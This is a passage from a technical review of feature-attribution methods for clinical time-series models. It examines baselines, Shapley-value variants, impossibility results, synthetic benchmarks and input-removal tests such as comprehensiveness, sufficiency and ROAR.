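All these methods are complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for the baselines:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb E\,f(X')$$

This is a useful check on the arithmetic, because a total that is clearly off means the program needs more samples or more points on the path. But it does not test the individual shares. In the first example, 1/3 and 2/3 add up to 1, but so do 1/2 and 1/2, or 5 and −4.

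Completeness means that scores can be combined by adding them. Our patient's lactate of 3.8 fills 12 cells with the real measurement at hour 6 and the 11 copies that follow. Each cell has its own score, and the sum of the 12 scores is the total for that lactate value.

Millarch and colleagues' model turns each fixed category, such as the ambulance crew's assessment of consciousness, into a vector, and they averaged the attributions over its entries. Averaging divides the total by the number of entries, which puts these scores on a different scale from the score for age. Readers can use the charts to rank the categories against one another, but not to compare a category directly with age.

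### What stands for no information

An integrated-gradients score includes the factor $x_i-x_i'$, so any reading equal to its baseline value scores exactly zero. Standardized data have a mean of zero, so with an all-zero baseline our patient's temperature would score zero if it were average, even if the model relied heavily on temperature and would have predicted a much higher risk had she been feverish. The zero score means only that her temperature did not move the prediction away from the baseline's.

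Zero often has more than one meaning. In the trauma model, it can stand for an average measurement, a missing one, or padding after the end of a patient's record. Millarch and colleagues describe zero as an uninformative default and add an indicator that marks which data are present. A baseline with every measurement set to zero represents a patient with no measurements if the indicators are off, and a patient whose measurements are all present and average if they are on. The model may predict very different risks for these two records. The path from the baseline to a real patient can also pass through an indicator value of 0.5, which did not occur in the training data.

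The choice of baseline can hide the effect of ordering a test. In the invented case from the start, the patient's predicted risk fell from 31% to 18% when the analyst deleted her lactate test, although the test's value made no difference. Suppose the flag that records whether the test was done has an effect that adds to the others. With a baseline that lacks the test, the flag scores 13 points. If 90% of the reference patients also had the test, the flag's average score is 1.3 points. Both scores are right for their baselines, but a doctor who saw the second might conclude that ordering the test hardly affected the prediction.

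Stays of different lengths cause a similar problem. Millarch and colleagues set all attributions after the end of a patient's record to zero, which is harmless if the model's mask already excludes those positions. Padding in the reference records is harder to handle. Most patients in the Danish data stayed less than a week, so a typical reference record probably contains only zeros on day 10. The day-10 scores for a patient still in hospital would then mostly be based on comparing her readings with padding instead of with other patients' readings.

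The choice of patients for the background sample can reverse the sign of an input's score. For a linear model, GradientSHAP gives each input its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the background average. Millarch and colleagues report a median lactate of 2.2 in the whole cohort and 3.9 among patients who died. In a linear model where higher lactate raises the predicted risk, our patient's lactate of 2.9 at hour 18 would have a positive score against a background average of 2.2 and a negative score against 3.9.

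At the cohort's death rate, the 1,000 reference patients for the trauma model would include about 39 who died. The attributions therefore mostly explain how a patient differs from people who survived. That may be a sensible comparison on arrival at hospital, but an intensive care doctor might want to know why one very sick patient has a higher risk than another. A sample of 1,000 may also include few patients who received a rare treatment. Another approach is to build a model that can predict from any subset of its inputs, as SHAPformer does by restricting its attention. A hospital cannot use this approach to explain a model it already has.

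### True to the model or true to the data

A Shapley calculation also needs a rule for setting the values of inputs the analyst has not yet switched. Under the interventional rule, the analyst draws these values from the background regardless of the patient's known values. Under the observational rule, the analyst draws them from patients who share those known values, much like conditional replacement.

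Suppose a model uses only the second of the two heart rates with a correlation of 0.95, so $f=x_2$, and the patient's standardized values are both 2. The interventional rule gives Shapley values of 0 and 2. Under the observational rule, knowing $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 1.9, so $x_1$ gets half of that increase, 0.95, although the model never uses it. The remaining 1.05 goes to $x_2$.

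*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so it got no credit under the interventional rule, but it got some under the observational rule because it is correlated with the inputs.

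They argue that the right choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the question. In a test on loan applications, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values and measured how much the predicted log odds of default fell. The interventional ranking produced a much larger fall, as one would expect if it picks out what the model uses. They then took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. In this simulation, the observational ranking found more of the 40 because it spread credit to genes correlated with the ones in the model.

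*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the interventional and observational rules as a source of controversy. But the interventional rule is clearly better for finding out what a model's output depends on, because it always gives an unused input a score of zero. GradientSHAP does the same, since the gradient for an unused input is zero everywhere. The observational rule is better for finding out which measurements carry information about the outcome, or whether a model indirectly relies on something its designers left out.

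### Two models that agree on every real patient

Identifying which inputs a model depends on is harder when two of them are always equal. Suppose one model computes $x_2$ and another computes $x_2+0.5(x_2-x_1)$. If $x_1=x_2$ in every record, the added term is always zero and the models make identical predictions. At (2,2) with a baseline of (0,0), integrated gradients give attributions of (0,2) for the first model and (−1,3) for the second, and both pairs sum to the prediction of 2.

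*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a July 2026 preprint, treats this difference as an error. It proposes a criterion called DAG-faithfulness, after the directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) used to show dependencies. The graph has an arrow from an input to the model's forecast if the input still carries information about the forecast when all the other inputs are known. An explanation is DAG-faithful if applying some threshold to its scores produces a graph that implies the same dependencies.

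The criterion requires that models that agree on all real data get the same scores, and that an input score zero if it adds no information beyond the other inputs. The preprint tests these two conditions on three linear functions of a series' values at two times. The first function uses only the later value, although the earlier value influences the later one in the data. The second uses both values. The third has an extra term, like the one above, that is zero on all real data. The preprint counts the earlier value's score as correct if it is zero for the first and third functions and positive for the second.

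| Method | Uses later value only | Uses both values | Extra term, zero on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, temporal version | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

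By this standard, every gradient method fails only on the third function. FIT and WinIT pass on the third function but miss the earlier value that the second function uses. Dynamask, which learns which parts of a series it can blur without changing the prediction, is the only method marked correct on all three. That result depends on a score of 0.01, but the same score counts as a failure for TS-MULE on the first function. A threshold of 0.05 would reverse both results.

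The results are easy to verify because the functions are simple, but the preprint does not test a trained transformer or GradientSHAP. GradientSHAP would fail the same way on the third function, since a linear model's scores depend on its coefficients. The preprint's general argument against SHAP is weaker than its example. It claims that both versions of SHAP credit the earlier value in the first function, but its table shows zero for KernelSHAP. The claim is true for the observational version, as the two heart rates show.

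DAG-faithfulness also requires an explanation to score two inputs at zero if they are always equal, even when the forecast depends entirely on them. Each input adds no information once the other is known, so by the preprint's definition neither has an arrow to the forecast. The definition also holds the model's other forecasts fixed. If the forecasts for two horizons always rise and fall together, holding one fixed can remove the arrows from the inputs to the other.

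Anyone who wants an explanation to describe the function a model computes, on or off the data, can reject the first condition outright. The second model does respond to $x_1$, and this could matter in a hospital. Suppose the inputs are the lactate cells for hours 7 and 8, and in training the hour 8 value was always a copy of the hour 7 value. If the hospital starts measuring lactate every hour, a patient might have values of 2 and 3. The first model would then output 3 and the second 3.5. The scores (0,2) and (−1,3) correctly reflect that difference in advance, which an explanation restricted to the old data could not do.

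A doctor could still take the −1 to mean that a high lactate at hour 7 lowered the forecast, when no training patient had a high value at hour 7 without the same value at hour 8. The simplest remedy is to add the two scores, which gives 2 for both models. This works because the inputs stay equal along the whole path from (0,0) to (2,2), so integrated gradients evaluate the model only on realistic records. The unrealistic changes enter when the method splits the slope between the two inputs. Adding the scores would also work for systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, because a blend of two realistic records keeps the mean consistent with the other two. An engineer looking for fragile behaviour should keep the scores separate.

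### What the impossibility results rule out

A complete explanation can correctly account for the difference from the baseline and still be wrong about the effect of a small change in a reading. Suppose two models each take one standardized input, with the baseline at 0 and the patient at 2. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $3x$ up to $x=1$ and $4-x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 2 for the patient, so the input scores +2 in both. But a small increase in the input from the patient's value raises A's output and lowers B's. If B fell more steeply and reached 0 at $x=2$, the input would score zero even though the output was changing fast at that point.

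*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The result covers any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The result also covers GradientSHAP, because the paper's formula for integrated gradients allows a distribution of baselines.

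The theorem needs two further conditions. The baselines must include some values outside the small range around the patient's reading where the user wants to know how the model behaves. The family of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear functions outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can. Then, for any score and any behaviour inside the range, the family contains a model with both. A user who sees only the score therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing when deciding between two behaviours, such as whether the output rises or falls with the input.

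This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the output behaved. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. An all-zero baseline was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum. None of the data were time series, so it is unclear how often a clinical transformer would behave like this.

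Attributions still carry information despite the theorem. In the one-input example, the attribution of +2 is exactly how much the output differs from the baseline's, for both models. The theorem does not rule out better results for restricted families of models, and for linear models these methods recover the behaviour exactly. It also does not show that a particular clinical model's scores are misleading.

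A positive Shapley score for lactate does not guarantee that a lower lactate would reduce the predicted risk, and a score near zero does not guarantee that the model ignores lactate, although Shapley plots are commonly read that way. In an analysis of cancer trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit, but the scores alone can't support that conclusion.

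The alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the user runs the model often enough and there is a limit on how fast its output can change. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. A doctor's question is usually much narrower. Trying 20 lactate values for our patient takes 20 runs, and the results show directly how the model's output changes, though not how the patient would respond to treatment.

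### Explaining a change in risk

A doctor watching a monitor may care less about why a risk is 40% than about why it has changed. As Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, point out, a fall from 70% to 40% is good news and a rise from 10% to 40% is alarming, though both end at the same number. Their method explains the effect of the newest readings:

$$\Delta=f(\text{history and new readings})-f(\text{history only})$$

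For the second term, DeltaSHAP fills the latest hour with each variable's previous value. It then estimates Shapley values without gradients by adding the new readings in 25 random orders and averaging each reading's effect. Suppose our patient's new heart rate alone raises her risk by 6 points, her new lactate alone lowers it by 2, and together they raise it by 3. The Shapley value is 5.5 points for heart rate and −2.5 for lactate. An unchanged reading gets zero, which makes sense when the question is about change.

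$\Delta$ can differ from the change in the displayed score. If the model uses a fixed window, such as the last 48 hours, moving forward an hour also drops the oldest readings, which contributed to the previous score but are in neither term of $\Delta$. The method also gives attributions only for readings from the latest hour, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss delayed effects of earlier readings.

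Researchers tested DeltaSHAP on LSTMs that predicted death within 24 hours from MIMIC-III and sepsis from a second intensive care dataset. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked quarter of the latest readings with previous values, one at a time, and added up the absolute changes in predicted risk. On MIMIC-III, this total averaged 0.23 percentage points for DeltaSHAP, 0.13 for integrated gradients and 0.06 for GradientSHAP. The differences are small, partly because only 2.5% of the predictions concerned a patient who died within 24 hours. When they measured the loss of AUC instead, DeltaSHAP and integrated gradients were almost level, at about 0.040 each.

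The first comparison favours DeltaSHAP because the test, like DeltaSHAP, replaces readings with the patient's previous ones. GradientSHAP can rank a lactate value carried forward from yesterday highly because it may differ greatly from a zero baseline. Replacing that value with the previous one changes nothing, so the ranking is scored as a mistake. When Kim and colleagues gave DeltaSHAP a zero baseline, its average fell from 0.23 to 0.08 points, close to GradientSHAP's. Most of DeltaSHAP's advantage therefore seems to come from its baseline, and GradientSHAP might do much better on this test if it also used the patient's previous readings.

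## Tests on synthetic series where the informative inputs are known

Nobody knows exactly which readings in real hospital records carry information about the outcome, so some researchers generate artificial series and put the information there themselves. They can then train a model on the series and check whether an explanation highlights the right variables at the right times. But the model may use only some of that information, and researchers can't tell which parts it uses just from knowing where they put it.

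### Planting a signal

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, filled artificial records with random noise. Each record was a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. In most datasets, they added 1 to each cell in a chosen block if the record belonged to the positive class and subtracted 1 if it belonged to the negative class. They then trained a network to tell the classes apart. The block could be large or small, could stay in one place or move between records, and could cover only a few variables or only a few time steps. Combining these layouts with seven kinds of background noise gave 70 datasets.

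Precision is the share of highlighted cells that lie inside the block, and recall is the share of the block that the explanation highlights. If an explanation highlights 100 cells and 60 of them fall in a 225-cell block, its precision is 60% and its recall is 27%.

Ismail and colleagues weighted each cell by its score $R$. If $H$ is the set of highlighted cells and $B$ is the block,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_{H\cap B}R}{\sum_{H}R},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\sum_{H\cap B}R}{\sum_{B}R}$$

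They calculated precision and recall at several cut-offs for what counts as highlighted and combined the results. The weighted recall is lenient because a block cell with a score of zero adds nothing to the denominator. An explanation that gave its entire score to one cell in the block would have perfect precision and recall, despite missing the other 224.

### Informative inputs and used inputs

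An accurate model need not use every informative input. The largest block covers 30 variables at 30 time steps, so 900 cells carry the same information about the class. If the noise is independent and Gaussian and the block stays in place, a single cell identifies the class correctly 84% of the time, and the average of nine cells does so 99.9% of the time. A model could therefore ignore the other 891 cells and still be almost perfect. A faithful explanation of this model would highlight only the nine cells it uses, for an unweighted recall of 1%. An explanation that highlighted the whole block would have a recall of 100%, even though it would be wrong about the model.

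Using cells outside the block can also improve a model's predictions. In one kind of background noise, each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus a new random amount. This noise builds up, so the block's first cell identifies the class only 67% of the time. Subtracting 0.9 times the value just before the block removes the carried-over noise and raises this to 84%. The benchmark treats that earlier value as noise because it doesn't indicate the class by itself, but a faithful explanation of a model that subtracts it would have to highlight it. Similarly, a patient's usual creatinine may be a poor guide to today's illness but can help to interpret today's result.

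Ismail and colleagues recognised that a model might not need all the informative cells, so they also replaced the highlighted cells with fresh noise and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. Each replacement value was realistic, but the training data never contained a partly replaced block.

### Right times, wrong variables

The benchmark compared gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, with sampled Shapley values and methods that alter inputs. Its permutation method measured changes in the model's output, so the results do not directly apply to permutation importance based on error. The benchmark did not test attention weights. The networks were a transformer, two kinds of LSTM, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the series. The main results cover models with over 95% accuracy.

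Most methods found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every variable at those steps, so recall across variables was high and precision was low. For our pneumonia patient, such a method would correctly pick out hour 41 but mark all seven variables when the model had used only lactate. The scores depended more on the network than on the explanation method, and many were close to those of a random ranking.

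The maps improved when Ismail and colleagues either rearranged the data into a single long series or treated each record as an image and used an image network. They conclude that the methods fail when time and variables are combined, but do not explain mathematically why.

A network's use of only part of the block can explain low recall, but it can't easily explain why noise variables score highly. When the noise is independent, cells outside the block carry no information about the class. A network might still have overfitted to some of them, and an explanation that highlighted those cells would then be faithful. The benchmark can't distinguish an unfaithful explanation from a faithful explanation of an overfitted model.

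A steep fall in accuracy didn't show that an explanation had identified the right inputs either. In most cases, the methods that produced the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall. An explanation can rank a few decisive cells first and list mostly irrelevant ones after them. The fall is still evidence that the model depended on the top cells, and for faithfulness that dependence matters more than whether the explanation covered the block.

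### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the methods were better at finding times than variables, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) works on top of an existing explanation method:

1. Set every variable at one time step to zero, recompute the explanation, and add up the absolute changes in all its scores. Repeat for every time step.
2. For the time steps with the largest totals, do the same with each variable.
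3. Multiply the time score by the variable score to get a score for each cell.

Adding TSR to plain gradients on the TCN raised precision from 0.328 to 0.381 and recall from 0.457 to 0.471 for blocks in the middle of the record. The gains were larger for moving blocks, where precision rose from 0.229 to 0.326 and recall from 0.394 to 0.456. Other methods also produced clearer maps with TSR, but GradientSHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did not clearly improve. TSR has therefore not been shown to fix GradientSHAP plots.

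TSR also requires many explanations of the same prediction, up to 384 for our patient's 48 hours and seven variables. A faster version scores each hour once and each variable once, which takes 55 explanations, and then multiplies the hour and variable scores. But if a model used lactate only at hour 6 and heart rate only at hour 40, this version would also highlight lactate at hour 40 and heart rate at hour 6. This error rarely lowers results on the benchmark because most of the benchmark's signals are rectangular blocks. WinTSR, a later variant, adds time windows.

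### Transformers on the same benchmark

*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) gives separate transformer results for ten of the block layouts, each with 1,000 training records. The table shows how far precision and recall exceeded those of a random ranking, averaged over the ten layouts, with negative numbers meaning worse than random.

| Network | GradientSHAP precision | GradientSHAP recall | Integrated gradients precision | Integrated gradients recall |
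|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.088 | 0.060 | −0.083 | 0.062 |
| LSTM with attention to its inputs | 0.198 | 0.182 | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| TCN | 0.235 | 0.185 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| Transformer | 0.069 | 0.171 | 0.061 | 0.182 |

The transformers classified 99% or 100% of test records correctly on every layout. GradientSHAP had the best precision of the six gradient-based methods tested on these models, but it exceeded the precision of a random ranking by only 0.026 to 0.132. Four of the six methods, including plain gradients, had lower average precision than a random ranking.

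With ordinary training, the plain LSTM had lower average precision and recall than the transformer for all six methods, so the paper's results don't support its description of transformers as having the worst interpretability in the benchmark.

The proposed remedy, saliency guided training, repeatedly masks inputs with small gradients and trains the network to give the same output without them. It raised GradientSHAP's precision advantage on the TCN from 0.235 to 0.288, but lowered it on the transformer from 0.069 to 0.023. These results offer little reason to use the method to make a clinical transformer easier to explain.

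### Signals spread over time

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023), Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues objected to the assumption that a model uses all of the planted signal and nothing else. They also pointed out that a network can detect a constant shift without learning anything about the order of values.

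Their artificial records have six variables and 500 time steps. Every variable contains a slow background wave. Two variables, chosen at random for each record, also contain a faster wave lasting 100 steps, and the others may contain a square wave as a distraction. The network is trained to classify whether the frequencies of the two faster waves add up to at least 60. A single reading contains almost no information about a frequency, so the network has to combine readings over time and across variables.

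Turbé and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring cells with random noise and measured the relative fall in the model's probability for the class. They used this test instead of precision and recall, although they knew where the waves were. They had already trained each network on records in which noise replaced up to 80% of the values, in short runs, so a fall in its output was more likely to reflect lost information than noise that was absent from training.

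They ran the same test on two real datasets. Ford A contains signals from a car subsystem, and the task is to detect a fault. The other dataset comes from 6,877 electrocardiograms, 1,857 of which show right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. They averaged each patient's heartbeats into one beat per lead. The table gives the area under the curve of falls for the transformer, where higher is better.

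| Ranking method | Synthetic | Ford A | Electrocardiogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.407 | 0.248 | 0.156 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.362 | 0.272 | 0.150 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.929 | 0.438 | 0.581 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.943 | 0.382 | 0.584 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.943 | 0.650 | 0.619 |

GradientSHAP was well above random on all three datasets and nearly matched sampled Shapley values on two of them, with much less computation. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to altered inputs, was close to random. This is good evidence that GradientSHAP can rank inputs that affect a transformer's output. However, the medical task used an average heartbeat, which is complete and regularly sampled, unlike data from two days of intensive care.

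The training method also limits how far the result generalizes. A network trained to cope with losing most of its input may learn to spread its reliance over many readings. Hospitals' models may not have been trained this way, so GradientSHAP could perform differently on them.

Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the scores were proportional to the cells' effects. If the removed cells accounted for 40% of the total positive score, removing them should have caused 40% of the total fall. None of the methods met this standard, so the team suggests treating the scores as a ranking.

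That is sensible advice, but the mismatch does not prove that the Shapley calculation was wrong. In the earlier example, heart rate and lactate together raised the patient's risk from 4% to 31%. Lactate's Shapley value was 15.5 of those 27 points, or 57%. Removing lactate from the full record would lower the risk to 10%, undoing 78% of the rise. Both percentages are correct. They differ because a Shapley value averages an input's effect over the orders in which inputs can be added, while a removal test uses only one order.

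The electrocardiogram model also illustrates that a model may not use every informative input. Its Shapley map suggested that it relied almost entirely on one lead, although cardiologists also use other leads to diagnose the condition. A benchmark that required the explanation to highlight every diagnostic lead would have given that map a lower score, even if it described the model accurately.

### A forecasting model trained to do without inputs

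Ismail's and Turbé's tests concern classification. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHAPformer, a transformer that forecasts the next 168 hourly values from the previous week. Most Shapley methods fill in missing inputs from background records, but SHAPformer can leave them out.

SHAPformer divides the inputs into groups, one for each past day of the target series and one for each other variable. During training, each group has a 50% chance of being masked in every example, so the model learns to forecast from whatever remains. To omit a group, SHAPformer sets the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero and lets no information from the group through. With 14 groups, the program runs the model on all $2^{14}=16{,}384$ subsets and calculates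 the groups' values exactly, using a variant of the Shapley formula that first treats the past days as one unit.

The 2026 journal version by Hertel and colleagues compares the resulting importances with known ones. The team generated 120,000 two-week series with daily and weekly patterns, holidays, seasonal effects and two irrelevant variables, and obtained the known importances by applying a Shapley calculation to the process that generated the data. The error in the table is the average difference from these known importances, in percentage points.

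| Explanation | Importance error on synthetic data | Seconds per explanation on electrical load |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.60 |
| WindowSHAP | 5.41 | 3.54 |
| PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | 484.34 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer weights | 8.04 | 0.03 |
| KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 136.65 |

WindowSHAP, PermutationSHAP and KernelSHAP all explained an ordinary transformer and filled in missing inputs with sampled values. Hertel and colleagues did not test GradientSHAP.

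Neither the past nor the future variable-selection weights of the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) matched the known importances, and combining them didn't help. The TFT's error on the synthetic data was 0.059, the same as the ordinary transformer's and close to SHAPformer's 0.060, so poor forecasting doesn't explain the mismatch. The two irrelevant variables also received some weight, because softmax weights are never exactly zero.

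This is evidence against reading selection weights as shares of importance. It is weaker evidence that the weights misdescribe the TFT, because the known importances describe how the data were generated. The TFT may have learned to rely on different inputs, such as the past series instead of the calendar. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of such a model would differ from their ground truth.

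The comparison also favours SHAPformer. When the team calculated the known importances, they kept the resampled inputs consistent with the ones already known, much like the observational rule. SHAPformer's masked training has a similar effect, because the model learns the expected outcome given the available inputs. PermutationSHAP instead samples missing inputs independently. Its larger error may therefore come partly from estimating a different quantity and partly from explaining a different model.

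Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer is true to both the model and the data, but this claim depends on what counts as the model. Suppose SHAPformer uses only $x_2$ when it has both of the correlated heart rates, and uses $0.95x_1$ when $x_2$ is missing. Then $x_1$ gets the same credit as under the observational rule, even though changing it in the complete record would not alter the forecast. The score is faithful to the model's behavior across all subsets of its inputs, but not to what this particular forecast depends on.

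Masked training did little harm to accuracy. On electrical load from a German grid operator, SHAPformer's error was 265.9 megawatts, compared with 263.1 for the ordinary transformer and 390.8 for the TFT. On electricity prices, it had the lowest error of the three. SHAPformer took between two and 13 times as long to train as the other two models. Explanations took less than a second on the real data, but 21.9 seconds on the synthetic data, where the model was larger and had one more input group.

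Hertel and colleagues have so far reported real applications of SHAPformer only in electricity. A clinical version would need coarse groups, because each additional group doubles the number of subsets. Treating each variable as one group would require only 128 subsets for our patient's seven variables, but about 137 billion for the 37 variables in the Physionet records. Training with missing inputs might still suit hospital data, where missing measurements are normal.

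### From planted signals to patients

The artificial series in these tests have a value for every variable at every step. Our patient's lactate result of 3.8 fills 12 cells, one measured and 11 copied. If benchmark designers planted a signal in that result, they would have to decide whether the copies and the "measured" flag also counted as informative. A model that used a copy would have the same information as one that used the measured value, but the precision of its explanation could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on that decision.

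In patient data, treatment makes it harder to define which inputs are informative. If an infection lowers a patient's blood pressure and a nurse brings it back to normal with noradrenaline, an hour later the drug dose may be a better indicator of how ill the patient is than the pressure. Synthetic series with a planted block of informative values don't reproduce this, because nothing responds to the block by hiding it and creating a new signal elsewhere.

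Confounding can make even the correct sign unclear. Noradrenaline, for example, can raise an accurate model's predicted risk while lowering the patient's actual risk. If a benchmark used the drug's causal effect as the correct answer, an explanation that correctly showed the drug raising the prediction would count as wrong. SHAPformer's test avoids this problem because its inputs include no treatments chosen in response to the patient's condition.

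Because of these simplifications, good scores are weak evidence that a method will work on intensive care data. Poor scores are more worrying, since there is no obvious reason why a method that highlights irrelevant variables in independent noise would do better when the variables are correlated. But the poor scores in Ismail's benchmark could partly reflect what the networks had learned rather than flaws in the explanation methods.

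Researchers could reduce that uncertainty by controlling what the model uses and leaving the patient records as they are. For example, they could replace temperature with a constant before it reaches a trained transformer, so that the output can't depend on the recorded temperature and any nonzero score for it would be wrong. Permutation importance and GradientSHAP would pass automatically, because both give an unused input a score of zero. An attention map with one token per variable could fail, because softmax would still give the temperature token some weight. A meaningful test of permutation importance and GradientSHAP would need a model with known responses of different strengths, such as a formula applied to real records. Sood and Craven's artificial models had known inputs of this kind, but their test data were also artificial.

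## Tests that remove inputs from patient records and other real series

Turbé and colleagues applied the removal test to artificial waves with a planted signal, but researchers can also run it on real patient records without one. They remove the readings that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the trained clinical model's output changes. A large change is evidence that the output depended on those readings. But researchers usually have to replace each removed reading with another value, and their choice of value affects the result.

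### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for language models in *ERASER* (2019), and researchers now use both for time series. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's predicted probability after an analyst removes the top-ranked inputs. Sufficiency is the fall after the analyst removes everything else. PyHealth, an open-source software library for clinical models, averages each measure over several cut-offs:

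$$\text{comp}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big[p(x)-p(x\setminus x_q)\big],\qquad \text{suff}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big[p(x)-p(x_q)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the full record, $x_q$ is its top-ranked $q$ percent, and $p$ is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. The default cut-offs in $B$ are 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness. It also has low sufficiency, despite the name, because its top inputs alone nearly reproduce the original prediction.

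Take the hypothetical model that gave our pneumonia patient a 31% risk using heart rate and lactate. If we follow the risk of death and remove or keep one input, the scores are:

| Top-ranked input | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 10% | 21 points | 14% | 17 points |
| Heart rate | 14% | 17 points | 10% | 21 points |

Ranking lactate first is better on both measures.

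PyHealth would handle this patient differently. At a 31% risk, the model's predicted class is survival, so the software reverses the signs of the scores and measures the fall in the probability of survival. The test then assesses the readings that pushed the prediction toward survival. When most patients survive, the average score mostly reflects explanations of low-risk predictions. Gradient-weighted attention has no negative scores, so reversing its signs would put the least relevant inputs first. To test it fairly, an analyst has to compute the map for survival directly.

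### What goes in the empty cell

By default, PyHealth replaces removed inputs with zero. It can also use the average across the batch of patients, or add random noise to the original value. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran separate tests that deleted the measurement, replaced it with the variable's median in the training data, or replaced it with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable. They treat the last as their main test because it produces the most realistic records.

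These choices can give opposite answers. In the invented case from the start, replacing the lactate result with another value leaves the predicted risk at 31%, so lactate's comprehensiveness is zero. Deleting the lactate entry from the record lowers the risk to 18%, so its comprehensiveness is 13 points. An explanation that ranked lactate first would fail the first test and pass the second, for the same model and patient.

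Removing inputs can also produce an unrealistic (off-manifold) record. The forecast may then change because the replacement creates an artificial jump, even if the original reading had little effect. Removing the same number of randomly chosen cells is a useful control because it also disturbs the record, but removing scattered cells may disturb it less than removing a contiguous block.

The replacement value can favour methods that use the same value as their baseline. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give a score of zero to any reading that is already zero, and replacing that reading with zero has no effect. A method that compares the patient with her own earlier readings does not benefit in this way. The effect can be large. In Kim and colleagues' tests, DeltaSHAP lost most of its advantage when they gave it a zero baseline.

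Yeo and colleagues' method has a related advantage, because it is trained on something close to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It learns recurring patterns from a model's internal vectors, then trains a selector to choose patterns that preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when dropped. It had the best comprehensiveness on four of the five networks tested, against competitors that included attention and integrated gradients, but most of those competitors had not been trained for this purpose.

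### Removing inputs and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to address the problem that altered records are unfamiliar to the network. The analyst replaces the top-ranked inputs with an uninformative value in every training and test record, trains a new network on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new network has seen such replacements during training, so a fall should reflect lost information. ROAR takes a lot of computation because it trains five networks for each combination of explanation method and share of inputs removed.

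But the new network may work differently from the one the analyst set out to explain. Suppose the original model uses the first of two identical heart-rate inputs and ignores the second. A faithful explanation ranks the first one highest. ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the second, and accuracy doesn't fall. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that accuracy may not drop until every redundant input is gone. *GANMEX* (2020), which compares ROAR with removal from a fixed model, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether an explanation finds the dataset's key features.

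*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR is biased towards blurry explanations. This could be a serious problem in clinical records, where our patient's lactate of 3.8 fills 12 cells. If a sharp map correctly highlights the only cell the model uses, ROAR removes that cell, but the new network can still read the result from the other 11. A blurry map that highlights all 12 would score better because ROAR would then remove the result completely.

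The replaced cells can even indicate a patient's outcome. If an explanation ranks lactate highly only for high-risk patients, only those patients will have their lactate set to the average. The new network can learn to associate that value with high risk, so its accuracy may remain high even though the explanation correctly identified lactate as important.

### ROAR on 43,005 intensive care stays

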